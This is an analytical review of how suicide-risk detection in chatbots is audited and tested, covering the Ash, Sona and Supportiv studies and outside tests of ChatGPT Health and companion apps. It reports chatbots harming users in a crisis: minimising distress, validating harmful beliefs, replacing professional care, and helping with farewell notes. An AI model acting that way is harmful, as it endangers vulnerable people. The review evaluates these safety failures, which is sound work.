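*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of scoring school assessments, found that passing only low-confidence cases to a larger model cut costs by 49% to 81% and median delay by 61% to 82%, depending on the model family. But the median falls sharply when most cases never reach the larger model, so it can hide the delay for those that do. In the earlier example, that slower group included 90% of the risky messages.

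## Audits of detectors in use

Unlike the conversations in a labelled test, those in a live service have no labels showing which ones involve risk. Clinicians have time to read only a small share of them, so the result of an audit depends heavily on which ones they read. In 2026, researchers published data from two chatbots in use, Ash and Sona, and from Supportiv, a service where people talk to one another.

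### How Ash watches for risk

Slingshot AI trained its chatbot, Ash, on de-identified psychotherapy data and fine-tuned it on examples annotated by experts. *Beyond Simulations* describes Ash as the main safeguard, because the company trained it to respond to suicide and self-harm risk itself and to refer users to 988 or a local equivalent.

The separate safety classifier combines an embedding model, tuned for high sensitivity, with a slower LLM that verifies the embedding model's flags. When the LLM confirms a flag, the app shows a banner with crisis resources, and the system monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns.

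The chatbot Ash doesn't control the banner, so a user who talks about a suicidal period years ago may see helpline details while Ash continues an ordinary conversation about it. That seems a reasonable way to handle an uncertain flag, since the user gets the phone number without Ash switching to a crisis script.

One user's private code shows why it helps to have two systems. The user had told the chatbot, Ash, that certain shapes and symbols stood for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and that colours showed how close the user felt to acting. Later the user wrote only in the code. The classifier didn't flag those messages, which never explicitly mentioned suicide or self-harm, but Ash recognised the code and offered crisis resources.

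This code belonged to one user, so no word list could have included it, and more training examples from other users wouldn't have helped the classifier much. Giving the classifier the user's earlier explanation, which the chatbot presumably still had access to, might have helped.

### The audit of 20,000 conversations

The researchers drew 10,000 random conversations from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December. An evaluation judge checked each conversation four times for suicidal ideation or NSSI. Two psychologists read each conversation that the judge flagged but the safety classifier did not. They agreed on 97% of these, and a third psychologist settled the rest.

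| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Already caught by the classifier, so not read | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Read by clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Risk confirmed by clinicians | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Chatbot had offered crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |

The clinicians therefore confirmed 80 risky conversations that the classifier had missed. In 77 of them, the chatbot had offered crisis resources on its own. The other three, all involving NSSI, were end-to-end misses, meaning that the user received no crisis resources. In every conversation where the clinicians found suicide risk, the user received crisis resources.

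The researchers raised the threshold in December because the September rule had produced more false flags than the clinicians could keep reading. The number of conversations the clinicians read for each one they confirmed fell from about six in September to about two in December.

The December rule also left some conversations unread. In September, 318 of the 576 flagged conversations had only one or two flags from the four runs, and nobody would have read them under that rule. None of the 318 was an end-to-end miss, which supports the decision. But the paper doesn't report how many of September's 45 classifier misses were among them. If many were, the December count of 35 is too low.

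At three flags out of four, September would have had 258 flagged conversations, close to December's 224, so the higher threshold doesn't mean that risk became less common.

### Why the classifier's sensitivity isn't 85%

The classifier caught 456 of the flagged conversations and missed 80 that clinicians confirmed, which gives an apparent sensitivity of 85% (456 / (456 + 80)).

This counts all 456 as correct catches, although no clinician read them for this review. The judge had flagged them too, but it was often wrong. Clinicians found no risk in 264 of the 344 flagged conversations they did read. A flag is more credible when the judge and the classifier agree, but both could easily misread the same angry remark or account of a past crisis.

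The calculation counts the classifier's catches without any check but counts its misses only after a strict one, so it makes the classifier look better than it is. Researchers who evaluate medical tests call this verification bias. The calculation also omits any risky conversation that the judge didn't flag, whether or not the classifier caught it.

#### An estimate from a random sample

The latest version of *Beyond Simulations* adds a check that allows a better estimate. Clinicians read 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000, without seeing the judge's or the classifier's results, and found suicidal ideation or NSSI in six, or 1%.

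If 1% of all 20,000 conversations showed risk, there were about 200. The classifier missed at least 80 of those, so it caught at most 120:

sensitivity ≤ (200 − 80) / 200 = 60%

This is a rough calculation from the published counts, and the paper doesn't report the classifier's sensitivity. With only six cases, the 95% interval for the share of risky conversations is wide, from 0.37% to 2.2%, or 74 to 432 conversations in the full set. The lowest values are impossible because clinicians had already confirmed 80. The classifier's sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from close to zero, if there were only slightly more than 80 risky conversations, to 81%, if there were 432.

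Even the top of this range is below 85%. If the classifier had caught 456 risky conversations and missed 80, at least 536 of the 20,000 would have shown risk. A random sample of 600 would then contain about 16 of them on average, and the chance of finding six or fewer would be under 1%.

The judge's flags give a second estimate of the total number of risky conversations. At the three-of-four threshold, the judge flagged 482 of the 20,000 conversations (258 in September and 224 in December). In the random sample it flagged 11, and clinicians confirmed six. If the same share of the 482 were correct, there would be about 263 risky conversations, and the classifier's sensitivity would be about 70%.

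The uncertainty in the count of six out of eleven alone gives a range of 29% to 80%. This estimate uses more of the audit's data than the first, but it assumes that the judge misses almost no risk. Together, the two estimates suggest that the classifier misses around a third of risky conversations, and perhaps many more.

#### A cheaper way to find out

The researchers could have narrowed this range considerably by having clinicians read some of the 456 conversations that both detectors flagged. Suppose the clinicians read a random 100 and confirmed that 26 were correctly flagged. That would imply about 119 correct flags among the 456, and the classifier's sensitivity among the conversations the judge flagged would be about 60%, with a range of roughly 50% to 67%. Reading 100 conversations takes a sixth as long as reading 600.

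Such a sample would contain many more risky conversations than one drawn from all 20,000, so it would be more informative for the same effort. It can't replace the random sample, though, because it leaves out conversations that neither detector flagged. In a good audit, reviewers would read some conversations from each group (flagged by both detectors, by either one alone, and by neither) and weight the results by group size.

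The researchers compared the clinicians' labels for the 600 conversations with the judge's verdicts and the chatbot's replies, but they don't report how many of the six risky conversations the classifier flagged. Six cases are too few to measure the classifier's sensitivity precisely, but the count would have given the only estimate that didn't depend on the judge.

### The judge's perfect score

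The judge flagged all six risky conversations in the random sample, so *Beyond Simulations* reports a sensitivity of 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54.1% to 100%. A judge that misses 40% of risky conversations would still flag all six about 5% of the time.

The judge's specificity is more certain. It left 589 of 594 harmless conversations unflagged, or 99.2%. Six of its 11 flags were correct, a precision of 55%, which is acceptable when flags only determine which conversations clinicians read.

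The judge and the clinicians also had to agree on what to look for. The researchers published the judge's prompt, which sets fairly strict criteria for a flag. A passing wish not to wake up counts only when there are other signs, such as feeling cut off from other people. Under the prompt, the judge should usually not flag a user who explicitly denies any intent and is engaged in the conversation, even when passive ideation is present. The prompt also describes false positives as "deeply harmful" because they damage trust.

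Under these rules, the invented remark "they'd all be fine without me" probably wouldn't be flagged unless the user also hinted at being gone. That policy is defensible for an app where people come to talk about distress. An operator who wants to offer a helpline after any wish to be dead would count more of the same 20,000 conversations as risky, and would probably find more that the detector missed.

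The prompt also contains a mistake. One passage states that Ash's detection system did not flag the conversation, which was false for at least the 456 conversations that the classifier caught. Another passage states that the system may or may not have flagged it. The first passage might have made the judge less likely to identify risk, but nobody has tested this.

#### What zero misses can rule out

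None of the 600 conversations was an end-to-end miss, because the chatbot had offered crisis resources in all six risky ones. The researchers turn this into an upper limit with the rule of three, a shortcut for samples in which an event never occurs:

upper 95% limit ≈ 3 / number of conversations read

If a random sample of 600 conversations contains no misses, the upper limit on the share of all conversations that are misses is 0.5%, at about 95% confidence. If the true share were 0.5%, a sample of that size would contain no misses only about 5% of the time, and a higher share would make that result even less likely.

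A limit of 0.5% is high given how rare risk was. Half a percent of 20,000 is 100 conversations, and only about 200 showed risk. The sample by itself is therefore compatible with Ash failing a large minority of the users who needed help. The six risky conversations alone support the same conclusion, since no failures in six is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 46%.

Larger samples improve the estimate only slowly. To show that fewer than one conversation in 10,000 is an end-to-end miss, clinicians would have to read about 30,000 conversations and find no misses. Random reading would be even less efficient on a general chatbot. If 0.05% of messages are risky, as OpenAI estimates, a random sample of 600 would contain an average of 0.3 risky messages.

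### How often Ash failed to offer help

The rate of end-to-end misses depends on what the three known misses are divided by.

| Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|
| All 20,000 conversations | 0.015% |
| The 800 that the judge flagged | 0.38% |
| An estimated 200 risky conversations | about 1.5% |
| The 80 risky conversations the classifier missed | 3.75% |

*Beyond Simulations* emphasises the 0.38%, but the 800 conversations behind it include 264 in which clinicians found no risk and 456 that they didn't read. A judge that raised more false flags would have made this rate look even better. The 3.75% (95% interval 0.8% to 10.6%) is easier to interpret. It means that when the classifier missed risk and the judge found it, the chatbot also failed to offer resources about one time in 27.

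This is good evidence that the chatbot covers most of the classifier's known misses. The evidence is much weaker for risk that the judge also missed. The researchers try to allow for this by dividing the three misses by the judge's sensitivity, which gives between 3 and about 5.5 end-to-end misses in the 20,000 conversations. This assumes the judge detects risk that the chatbot missed as reliably as it detects risk in general. The chatbot had correctly handled all six cases used to measure the judge's sensitivity, so they can't support that assumption. A hint subtle enough for both the classifier and the chatbot to miss is probably harder for a judge to detect too.

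The audit counts how often the chatbot offered help when the classifier had missed the risk, but not how often the classifier's banner appeared when the chatbot had offered no help. An operator would need the second number to decide whether the classifier is worth running, because it measures how often only the classifier caught the risk. Finding it would require checking the chatbot's replies in the 456 conversations, and the count could still be skewed because a confirmed flag may have changed how the system handled later replies.

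#### Three misses and the meaning of help

The researchers' descriptions of the three misses show how hard some are to judge. In one, the user wrote the ambiguous abbreviation "SH" at the end of the conversation. In another, Ash persuaded the user to promise to contact a person but gave no hotline. It recommended 988 two sessions later. In the third, Ash talked the user through an urge to self-harm without offering resources, which the user had received a week earlier and received again three days later. The user left feedback saying the urge had gone away.

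The January version of *Beyond Simulations* called these "edge cases" rather than real false negatives. The latest version counts all three as misses, which is better because the rate would otherwise depend on how lenient researchers are when they review each miss. Still, the third user seems to have been helped, so the rate really measures whether Ash provided a phone number.

Insel (2026) points out in *Chatbot Safety* that there is little evidence that showing crisis line details works. In the one study of uptake that Insel mentions, about a third of users said they would call, but nobody verified how many did.

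Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, found the January results reassuring but noted that nobody knew how much risk the judge had missed. The random sample was a sensible way to estimate this, but it contained only six risky conversations, too few for a reliable estimate.

Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, and the company partly funded the research of a fifth. The transcripts are private, so outsiders can't recheck the labels. All the conversations came from users who had agreed to share their data for research. People who hide suicidal thoughts may be less willing to agree, so the audit may contain too few of the conversations where risk is hardest to detect.

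### Sona: asking users directly

Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, followed adults who used Sona, a wellbeing chatbot that works by voice or text. They recruited the participants through online research platforms, and could compare what users wrote to the chatbot with what they answered when asked about suicidal thoughts.

All participants filled in the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire. The last question asks how often, in the past two weeks, the person has had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Any answer other than "not at all" alerted a team of clinicians, who tried to phone the participant. The app also showed crisis resources immediately.

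The first phase, in April 2026, used only the questionnaire. Of 624 participants, 81 (13%) triggered an alert. The second phase, in July, had 650 participants, all with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. It added an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.7, which read the whole transcript after each conversation and raised an alert if it found suicidal ideation, current or imminent self-harm, or imminent harm to someone else. The judge also received summaries of earlier conversations, but these couldn't trigger an alert without evidence in the current one.

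Over 30 days, the second phase produced 284 alerts from 172 participants. The questionnaire triggered 234 of them and conversations triggered 50. At most 50 participants could have had an alert from a conversation, so at least 122 had alerts only from the questionnaire.

Clinicians reviewed the available conversations of participants who had triggered either kind of alert and found no further active suicidal ideation that should have raised one, so the judge did not necessarily miss the 122 people. Most of them had apparently not told Sona about active suicidal thoughts, or had only the passive thoughts that the questionnaire also covers. A detector that reads conversations can't flag what users leave out, so asking them directly may help more than adding another classifier.

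The comparison puts the judge at some disadvantage, because every participant had to answer the questionnaire but could choose whether to discuss suicidal thoughts with Sona. Glasner and colleagues also acknowledge that some participants may have hidden suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire because they knew certain answers could lead to a phone call.

#### What the clinicians found

In the second phase, clinicians reached 73 of the 172 participants, or 42%. They used the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ), which cover recent suicidal thoughts and any past attempt, and completed 71 assessments with 53 people.

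| Result of assessment | Number |
|---|---|
| Negative | 30 |
| Positive, with no suicidal thoughts at that moment | 40 |
| Positive, with suicidal thoughts at that moment | 1 |

The judge's precision can't be calculated from the 41 positive results in 71 assessments, because only 21 of the assessments followed alerts from conversations, and Glasner and colleagues don't give separate results for those. A positive result can also reflect an attempt many years ago. Someone may deny to a stranger on the phone what they told the chatbot earlier, so a negative result doesn't prove that the alert was false.

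Clinicians found the one person who reported suicidal thoughts at the time of the assessment through the questionnaire, not the judge. This participant had triggered an alert at the start of the study, but nobody could reach them. A month later they triggered another alert, replied by text message and described concrete plans. The clinician asked the county crisis service for a welfare check. When police visited, the participant denied any intent and wasn't taken to hospital.

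#### How quickly help arrived

Clinicians first tried to contact participants an average of 11.5 minutes after an alert (median 7 minutes), though Glasner and colleagues could calculate this for only 91 of the 284 alerts. For conversations, the figures also exclude an earlier delay, because the judge ran only after the conversation ended. If a user mentioned suicidal thoughts and then talked for another half hour, the clinicians didn't learn of it until afterwards. Sona itself had instructions to respond to disclosures during the conversation.

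Alerts from conversations are also harder to staff. The team scheduled the questionnaire for hours when clinicians were on duty. Only 3 of its 234 alerts came at a weekend, when no clinicians were on duty, compared with 8 of the 50 conversation alerts. A service with 100,000 similar users would get about 7,700 conversation alerts a month, though a general chatbot's users would probably trigger far fewer per person.

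In the second phase, clinicians couldn't reach 99 participants, 55 of whom had at least one more conversation with Sona. The team emailed crisis resources to people it couldn't reach by phone, but no clinician had assessed these participants, so the chatbot's replies still mattered.

Seven participants who had been contacted after an alert gave interviews. They generally liked hearing from a person, but several were surprised, including some who remembered the app's warning that they might be contacted. One felt uncomfortable giving an emergency contact's number to an unexpected caller. People who ignored the calls may well have felt differently.

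#### The judge's sensitivity in a separate test

Glasner and colleagues also ran the unchanged judge on CRADLE-Dialogue, a set of conversations labelled by four clinical experts. The judge flagged all 58 conversations with ongoing active suicidal ideation (95% confidence interval 93.8% to 100%) and 2 of the 309 harmless ones.

These results are excellent, but they cover only the clearest cases. The positive group contained only conversations with active ideation, and the harmless group excluded any conversation with a lesser warning sign. A live service also has to handle the conversations in between, such as those with a passive wish to be dead or a remark that may or may not be a joke.

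In their review of real conversations, the clinicians read only those of participants who had triggered an alert, which left out 478 of the 650 participants. If one of those 478 hinted at suicidal thoughts and the judge missed it, the review would have missed it too. Glasner and colleagues accept that they couldn't measure how often this happened. They could have begun to estimate it by having clinicians read a random sample of conversations from participants without alerts.

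### Supportiv: a classifier beside human moderators

The largest of the three datasets comes from chats between people. In *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support*, Shukla, Balaji and colleagues (2026) analysed 169,181 chats from 2024 on Supportiv, an anonymous service that puts people with similar problems into small groups, each led by a trained human moderator. All the researchers are current or former Supportiv employees.

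The classifier is a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, with 125 million parameters. Experts labelled messages from Supportiv's own chats to train it. This avoids the difference between training text and text in use that made Zhang and Ren's Reddit classifier fail. The team chose many of the examples from messages for which its predictions were least certain, and retrained it on errors found in use.

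When the classifier flags a message, the moderator reads the chat and can ask the user directly whether they want to die right now. Moderators can also ask this without a flag. Users who say yes are sent to a page of crisis resources, as are those who give an unclear answer and then won't promise to stay safe for the next 24 hours. Users who talk about suicide but deny any current intent count as having passive ideation.

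| | Moderator began the risk protocol | Moderator did not |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flagged | 12,602 | 14,735 |
| Classifier did not flag | 1,799 | 140,666 |

Shukla and colleagues report a sensitivity of 87.5%, a precision of 46.1% and a false positive rate of about 9.5%, treating the moderators' decisions as correct. Supportiv accepts the low precision because a false flag takes up only a moderator's attention.

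Risk was common on this service. Shukla and colleagues report that 3.19% of chats included suicidal ideation, but they divided the 14,401 users with ideation by 449,946 user visits. Dividing by the number of chats would give about 8.5%. The precision of 46% depends on this high prevalence and would be much lower on a general chatbot.

#### What the comparison can and cannot show

The moderators could see the classifier's flags, so their decisions aren't an independent standard. A flag draws attention to a message that a busy moderator might have passed over, and if the moderator then acts, the study counts the flag as a correct detection. If the classifier doesn't flag a hint of self-harm risk and the moderator misses it too, the study counts the chat as harmless. Both effects make the classifier's sensitivity look higher than it is.

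The second effect could be large because the group that neither flagged contains 140,666 cases. If just 1% of them actually showed risk, the classifier would have missed another 1,407, and its sensitivity would fall from 87.5% to about 80%. Shukla and colleagues had GPT-4o mini check the moderators' classifications. They describe disagreements as rare but don't give a number. By their own count, 1,799 users the classifier left unflagged had suicidal ideation, yet they conclude that none did.

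Precision may be understated, because some of the 14,735 flags counted as false may have been correct flags that a moderator dismissed. Checking this would require people to read a random sample from each of the four groups without seeing the detector's or the moderator's verdict.

The most solid finding is that human moderators caught 1,799 cases the classifier didn't flag, about one in eight of all the cases they acted on. A service that relied on this classifier alone would have missed those people. It's impossible to tell how many cases the moderators would have missed without the classifier. The classifier flagged the risk before the moderator acted in 81% of active cases and 78% of passive ones, but the moderator might have noticed many of these anyway.

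The timing figures have the same limitation. In active cases, moderators began the risk protocol an average of 71 seconds after the classifier's flag. That interval includes the time moderators took to read the chat, decide what to do and type the question, so it doesn't show how much sooner the classifier noticed risk than a person would have. For users with active ideation, crisis resources followed an average of 245 seconds after the moderator's final question, partly because moderators and other users often kept talking with the person.

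Supportiv could measure the benefit of the flags by replaying old chats to moderators who hadn't seen them, showing the flags to some moderators and not to others. This would be safer than delaying the flags by a minute or two in some live chats, which would be hard to justify when people are at risk.

These results also may not carry over to chatbots. Supportiv's users join a group to discuss a problem and know that a moderator is present, while a chatbot conversation has no moderator to notice what the classifier misses. Most of the users who disclosed suicidal ideation and gave their age were between 13 and 30, but Shukla and colleagues don't report the classifier's sensitivity by age.

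## Tests of chatbot products by outside researchers

Outside researchers can send messages to a chatbot and record the reply and any banner or helpline number shown with it. They don't have the detector results that were available in the Ash and Supportiv audits. If they write, "I've been having thoughts of suicide," and no banner appears, they can't tell from the screen whether the classifier scored the message too low, a judge rejected the classifier's flag, or the app failed to display the banner.

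Good answers are just as hard to trace. When a reply contains a helpline number, a detector may have triggered it, or the chatbot may have offered it while every detector missed the message. Some responses to a flag, such as a review by staff, never appear on screen. Researchers testing a product can therefore find out whether it offered the user help, but not which tier the company needs to fix.

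### The ChatGPT Health banner

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, on 7 January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health through its website from 9 to 11 January. Most of their cases concerned physical illness, but seven described patients with suicidal thoughts. Each of these seven patients had two vignettes (short case descriptions), one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as test results. The researchers ran each of the 14 vignettes in 16 variants, which changed details such as the patient's race or sex.

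ChatGPT Health has a "Help is available" banner that links to the 988 crisis line. The banner appeared for 4 of the 14 vignettes, but did not appear in any of the 160 runs of the other 10.

The oddest result came in the case of a 27-year-old who had had suicidal thoughts for weeks, had thought of a method and was looking for help. The banner appeared in all 16 runs without blood test results but in none of the 16 that included normal results, even though normal blood tests are no evidence that a person with suicidal thoughts is safe.

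ChatGPT Health advised this patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in every run of both versions. The model that wrote the replies had evidently detected the suicidal thoughts, so the fault was probably in whatever controls the banner. The researchers counted only banners, and a reply can offer help without one, so the product as a whole didn't necessarily miss the risk in the ten vignettes without a banner.

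Ramaswamy and colleagues also conclude that the banner was "paradoxically inverted" relative to clinical severity, because it appeared less often for patients who had identified a method. The evidence for this is thin. The banner appeared for one of the six vignettes with active ideation and an identified method, and for three of the other eight. If the banner's appearance were unrelated to whether the patient had identified a method, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than half the time (p = 0.58, exact test). The 16 variants add little evidence because their text is nearly identical.

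The effect of the test results is much better established, at least for this patient. At least one other patient must also have had the banner in one version and not in the other, because the other three vignettes with a banner came from six patients with two vignettes each.

#### Why test results might remove a banner

Several faults could produce the same result, and OpenAI would need different records to identify each one.

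| Possible cause | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The added medical text lowered the classifier's score | The scores for both versions, and the threshold |
| The detector read only part of the longer message | The exact text the detector received |
| The app treated the message as a medical query and skipped the crisis check | A list of the tiers that ran |
| A judge took the normal results as reassurance and rejected a flag | The classifier's flag and the judge's answer |
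| The detector read the chatbot's reply, which discussed the test results | The detector's input and score for each reply |
| A tier raised a flag, but the app didn't show the banner | The flag, and the app's display log |
| OpenAI changed the product between runs | The time and software version of each run |

The split between 16 and zero makes a borderline score less likely, because some of the 16 variants would probably have landed on the other side of the threshold. A large drop in the score or a skipped check would explain the result better.

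A simple keyword rule that could show the banner on its own is also unlikely to be the cause. Adding blood tests doesn't remove the patient's words, so the rule would have matched both versions unless it excluded medical text or didn't receive the whole message.

Outside researchers could narrow the list of explanations further without any logs. They could move the medical test results after the disclosure, which would matter if the detector truncated the message. They could also replace the test results with a harmless paragraph of the same length. If the banner then came back, the medical content would be a better explanation than the length. But they still couldn't tell whether the banner was missing because of a low classifier score or an LLM judge's decision not to flag the message.

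#### OpenAI's reply and a partial retest

OpenAI disputed the study's design. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was a "misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Health Underestimates Medical Emergencies, Study Finds* (2026), the company said that real conversations often include follow-up questions that can change the assessment. It also said that safety improvements were still coming and that the product was available only to a limited group.

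The point about follow-up questions is fair for medical advice, since a doctor would also ask for more details. It is much less convincing for the banner, because someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts could use a helpline number straight away. None of these objections explains why blood tests would make the banner disappear.

The study's best-known result, that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies, depends heavily on the test's format. The researchers required the chatbot to choose one of four levels of urgency. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six general models on the basic versions of the same emergency vignettes. The models recommended too little urgency in 17% of answers to the original prompts and in 50% of free-text answers to rewritten prompts.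 All the free-text errors were recommendations to get care the same day, which the scoring put one level below going to the emergency department.

The banner result doesn't have this scoring problem, because a banner either appears or it doesn't. The format could still have affected it, since the prompts included instructions such as answering only from the information given, and a detector might treat a message that looks like an exam question as less worrying. That might help explain the ten vignettes without a banner, but not the difference between the 27-year-old's two versions, which had nearly the same format.

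Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because it wasn't available in their region. Nobody appears to have published a retest of the banner. A retest would take little work, since the vignettes are public and there are only 224 messages to send. It should also include new wordings, because a company could fix the published cases without fixing the underlying fault.

### Companion apps and general chatbots in longer conversations

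In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared six products through their public interfaces between May and July 2026. Most of the researchers work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. Four of the products were general chatbots. The other two, Replika and Character.AI, were companion apps, which are built around a relationship with a character. On Character.AI, the team tested characters called Best Friend, Therapist and Bully Cheerleader.

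A language model played six users, ranging from teenagers to an elderly widow, each at two stages of crisis. At the ideation stage the user had passive suicidal thoughts but no plan, and at the planning stage the user had an explicit plan. The team kept ten 20-turn conversations for each combination of user, stage, and product or character, for a total of 960.

GPT-5.4 then checked every reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as minimising the user's distress, validating harmful beliefs or taking the place of professional care. It also judged whether the chatbot had recognised the risk. The table covers both stages. The recognition figures for the general chatbots are averages of the two, and 44–58% is the range across the companion apps.

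| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful instances | Risk fully recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, Therapist | 92.5% | 44–58% |
| Character.AI, Bully Cheerleader | 86.7% | 44–58% |
| Character.AI, Best Friend | 85.0% | 44–58% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 85% |
| Replika | 76.7% | 44–58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 88% |

Companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful instances per conversation and general chatbots averaged 5.0. But among the general chatbots, Grok averaged 12.0 and the other three were much lower, so the type of product explains less than these averages suggest. Grok usually recognised the crisis and still behaved harmfully, so recognising risk isn't enough to prevent harm. The difference between the two safest products, Claude (12 of 120 conversations) and GPT-5.5 (20 of 120), could easily be due to chance,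 so their order is uncertain.

The gap in crisis referrals was even wider. Crisis-referral coverage, presumably the share of conversations with a referral, was 5.4% for companion apps and 82.9% for general chatbots.

Products also responded differently when the user had a plan. The share of GPT-5.5's conversations with five or more harmful instances fell from 23.3% at ideation to 10.0% at planning, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. Replika's average number of harmful instances tripled from 6.0 to 18.0. An increase that large suggests that the stage of crisis matters a great deal, although Liao and colleagues call the harm from companion apps "crisis-agnostic".

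Recognition seemed to get worse at the planning stage, even for Claude, which dropped from 100% to 76.7%. The scoring may explain part of this, because a conversation couldn't count as fully recognised if the chatbot missed a single message about planning, a rule that would rarely apply at the ideation stage.

The biggest weakness is that the validation didn't compare GPT-5.4's labels with human labels on the conversations, although six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours. The differences between the worst and best products are probably too large for grading errors to explain. The exact rates are less reliable, and so are GPT-5.4's grades for an OpenAI product, because OpenAI also made the judge.

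### Recognising distress and offering help

The TIME article by Nix, published on 9 October 2026, is almost certainly based on *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from the AI data company Scale AI. *DistressBench* came out the same month and reports the same gap between spotting distress and referring users to help.

Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations, most with one or three user messages. They also agreed on criteria for a good final reply in each conversation, such as acknowledging the crisis or naming a suitable service. Three LLM judges checked the replies of 25 models against these criteria. The median model met 71.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the best met 88.4%.

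The models met every criterion for recognising the crisis in 36,337 conversations, but in 12,824 of these (35.3%) they missed at least one criterion for directing the user to help. Those criteria required more than offering some route to human help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed criterion and found that 94.5% still offered such a route.

Multiplying the two rates gives a better idea of how often a recognised crisis led to no help:

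35.3% × 5.5% ≈ 1.9%

The uncertainty in the sample of 200 gives a range of about 1% to 3%. The figure is about 6% if only the final reply is counted, because some models gave a helpline early in the conversation and didn't repeat it. Whether they should repeat it is debatable, since a user who got the number two messages ago still has it but may need encouragement to use it.

The 1.9% figure covers only the crises that the models fully recognised, which made up about two-thirds of the conversations. The rest can't all count as missed crises, because the clinicians disagreed about whether a reply has to name the distress or can show understanding in other ways.

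When models were given two replies and a criterion that one of them had failed, they could usually tell which reply met it. Without the criterion, they tended to prefer their own reply. This fits the finding by Goel and colleagues that a written response protocol made replies much safer. If a chatbot notices distress but gives vague advice, giving it clearer instructions may help more than adding another detector.

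A banner could fill the same gap, but Rein and colleagues tested models through a developer API, so their results leave out any banner a consumer product would have added. DistressBench therefore measures the chatbot without the other tiers, and can't establish how often users of a finished product go without help.

Other tests also found that models do better when the task makes the risk obvious. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) asked models outright how urgently a person needed care. The models underestimated the urgency of only 5.5% of emergencies, and 97% of all their errors were overestimates. By contrast, Axios (2026) reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations in which most models were too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent.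 The same difficulty arises in the conversation about missed shifts, where the chatbot's task is to finish an email.

### Twenty-nine chatbots and a strict standard

*Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation* (Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski, *Scientific Reports*, August 2025) is an older study often cited for the finding that no mental health chatbot responded adequately to a suicidal user. According to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, the researchers sent each chatbot a fixed series of messages based on the Columbia scale, starting with low mood and ending with a statement that the user was about to act.

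The researchers checked whether each chatbot reacted consistently and responsibly, gave a correct emergency number, advised contacting a specialist and clearly stated its limits. None of the 29 chatbots met the full standard. Elbarbary and colleagues report that 51.72% were marginal and 48.28% inadequate, or 15 and 14 chatbots. According to Scienceline (2026), five of the 29 were general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, so calling all of them mental health chatbots is not quite accurate.

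The chatbots had the most trouble with emergency numbers. Most gave American numbers, and only just over half gave the right one after the researchers entered a location. This is a serious failure for a user in Poland, but a chatbot can detect a crisis and still give the wrong number because it lacks the user's location. The result is therefore good evidence that these products handled crises poorly in 2025, but only weak evidence of how well they detected risk.

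A newer assessment of AI mental health apps, *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*, suggests that the problem persists. No app earned a "good" rating for crisis support, and the average score was 24.9 out of 65.

### How the design of a test affects its result

The four main tests differ in almost every respect, so their failure rates can't be ranked against one another.

| Test | User's messages | Length | Access |
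|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Fixed vignettes | One message | ChatGPT Health website |
| Liao and colleagues | Written by a language model during the chat | 20 turns | Public interfaces |
| Rein and colleagues | Fixed, written by clinicians | Mostly one or three messages | Developer connection |
| Test of 29 chatbots | Fixed, increasingly serious | Several messages | Mostly mental health apps |

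Sending every product the same fixed messages makes comparisons fair and retests easy, but a scripted user can't answer if the chatbot asks whether they are safe. Using a simulated user solves this, although the conversation then differs somewhat between products. If a companion app encourages hopelessness, for example, the simulated user may send more hopeless messages. This is realistic, but it makes the chatbot's behaviour harder to separate from the user's.

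Short tests can also make products look safer than they are. Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe* describes an assessment by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which used teen accounts where it could. The chatbots did fairly well in brief exchanges about explicit problems but much worse in long conversations. Common Sense Media (2025) found that the chatbots missed warning signs scattered across several messages.

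*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* provides the best evidence on the choice of interface. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbots the same 30 questions about suicide, each 100 times through the public website and 100 times through the developer interface. Clinicians had already rated how risky it would be to answer each question.

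| Risk of answering | Answered directly, developer interface | Answered directly, public website |
|---|---|---|
| High | 80.1% | 48.4% |
| Very high | 24.8% | 4.6% |

A company's own website may add instructions, filters and other safeguards that a developer would have to build separately. They are a likely reason for the gap, but the study can't isolate their effect. Some of the indirect answers on the websites were failed web searches rather than refusals, and Gemini answered directly slightly more often on its website than through the developer interface. An operator who builds a chatbot on someone else's model still shouldn't assume it will be as cautious as the model's own website.

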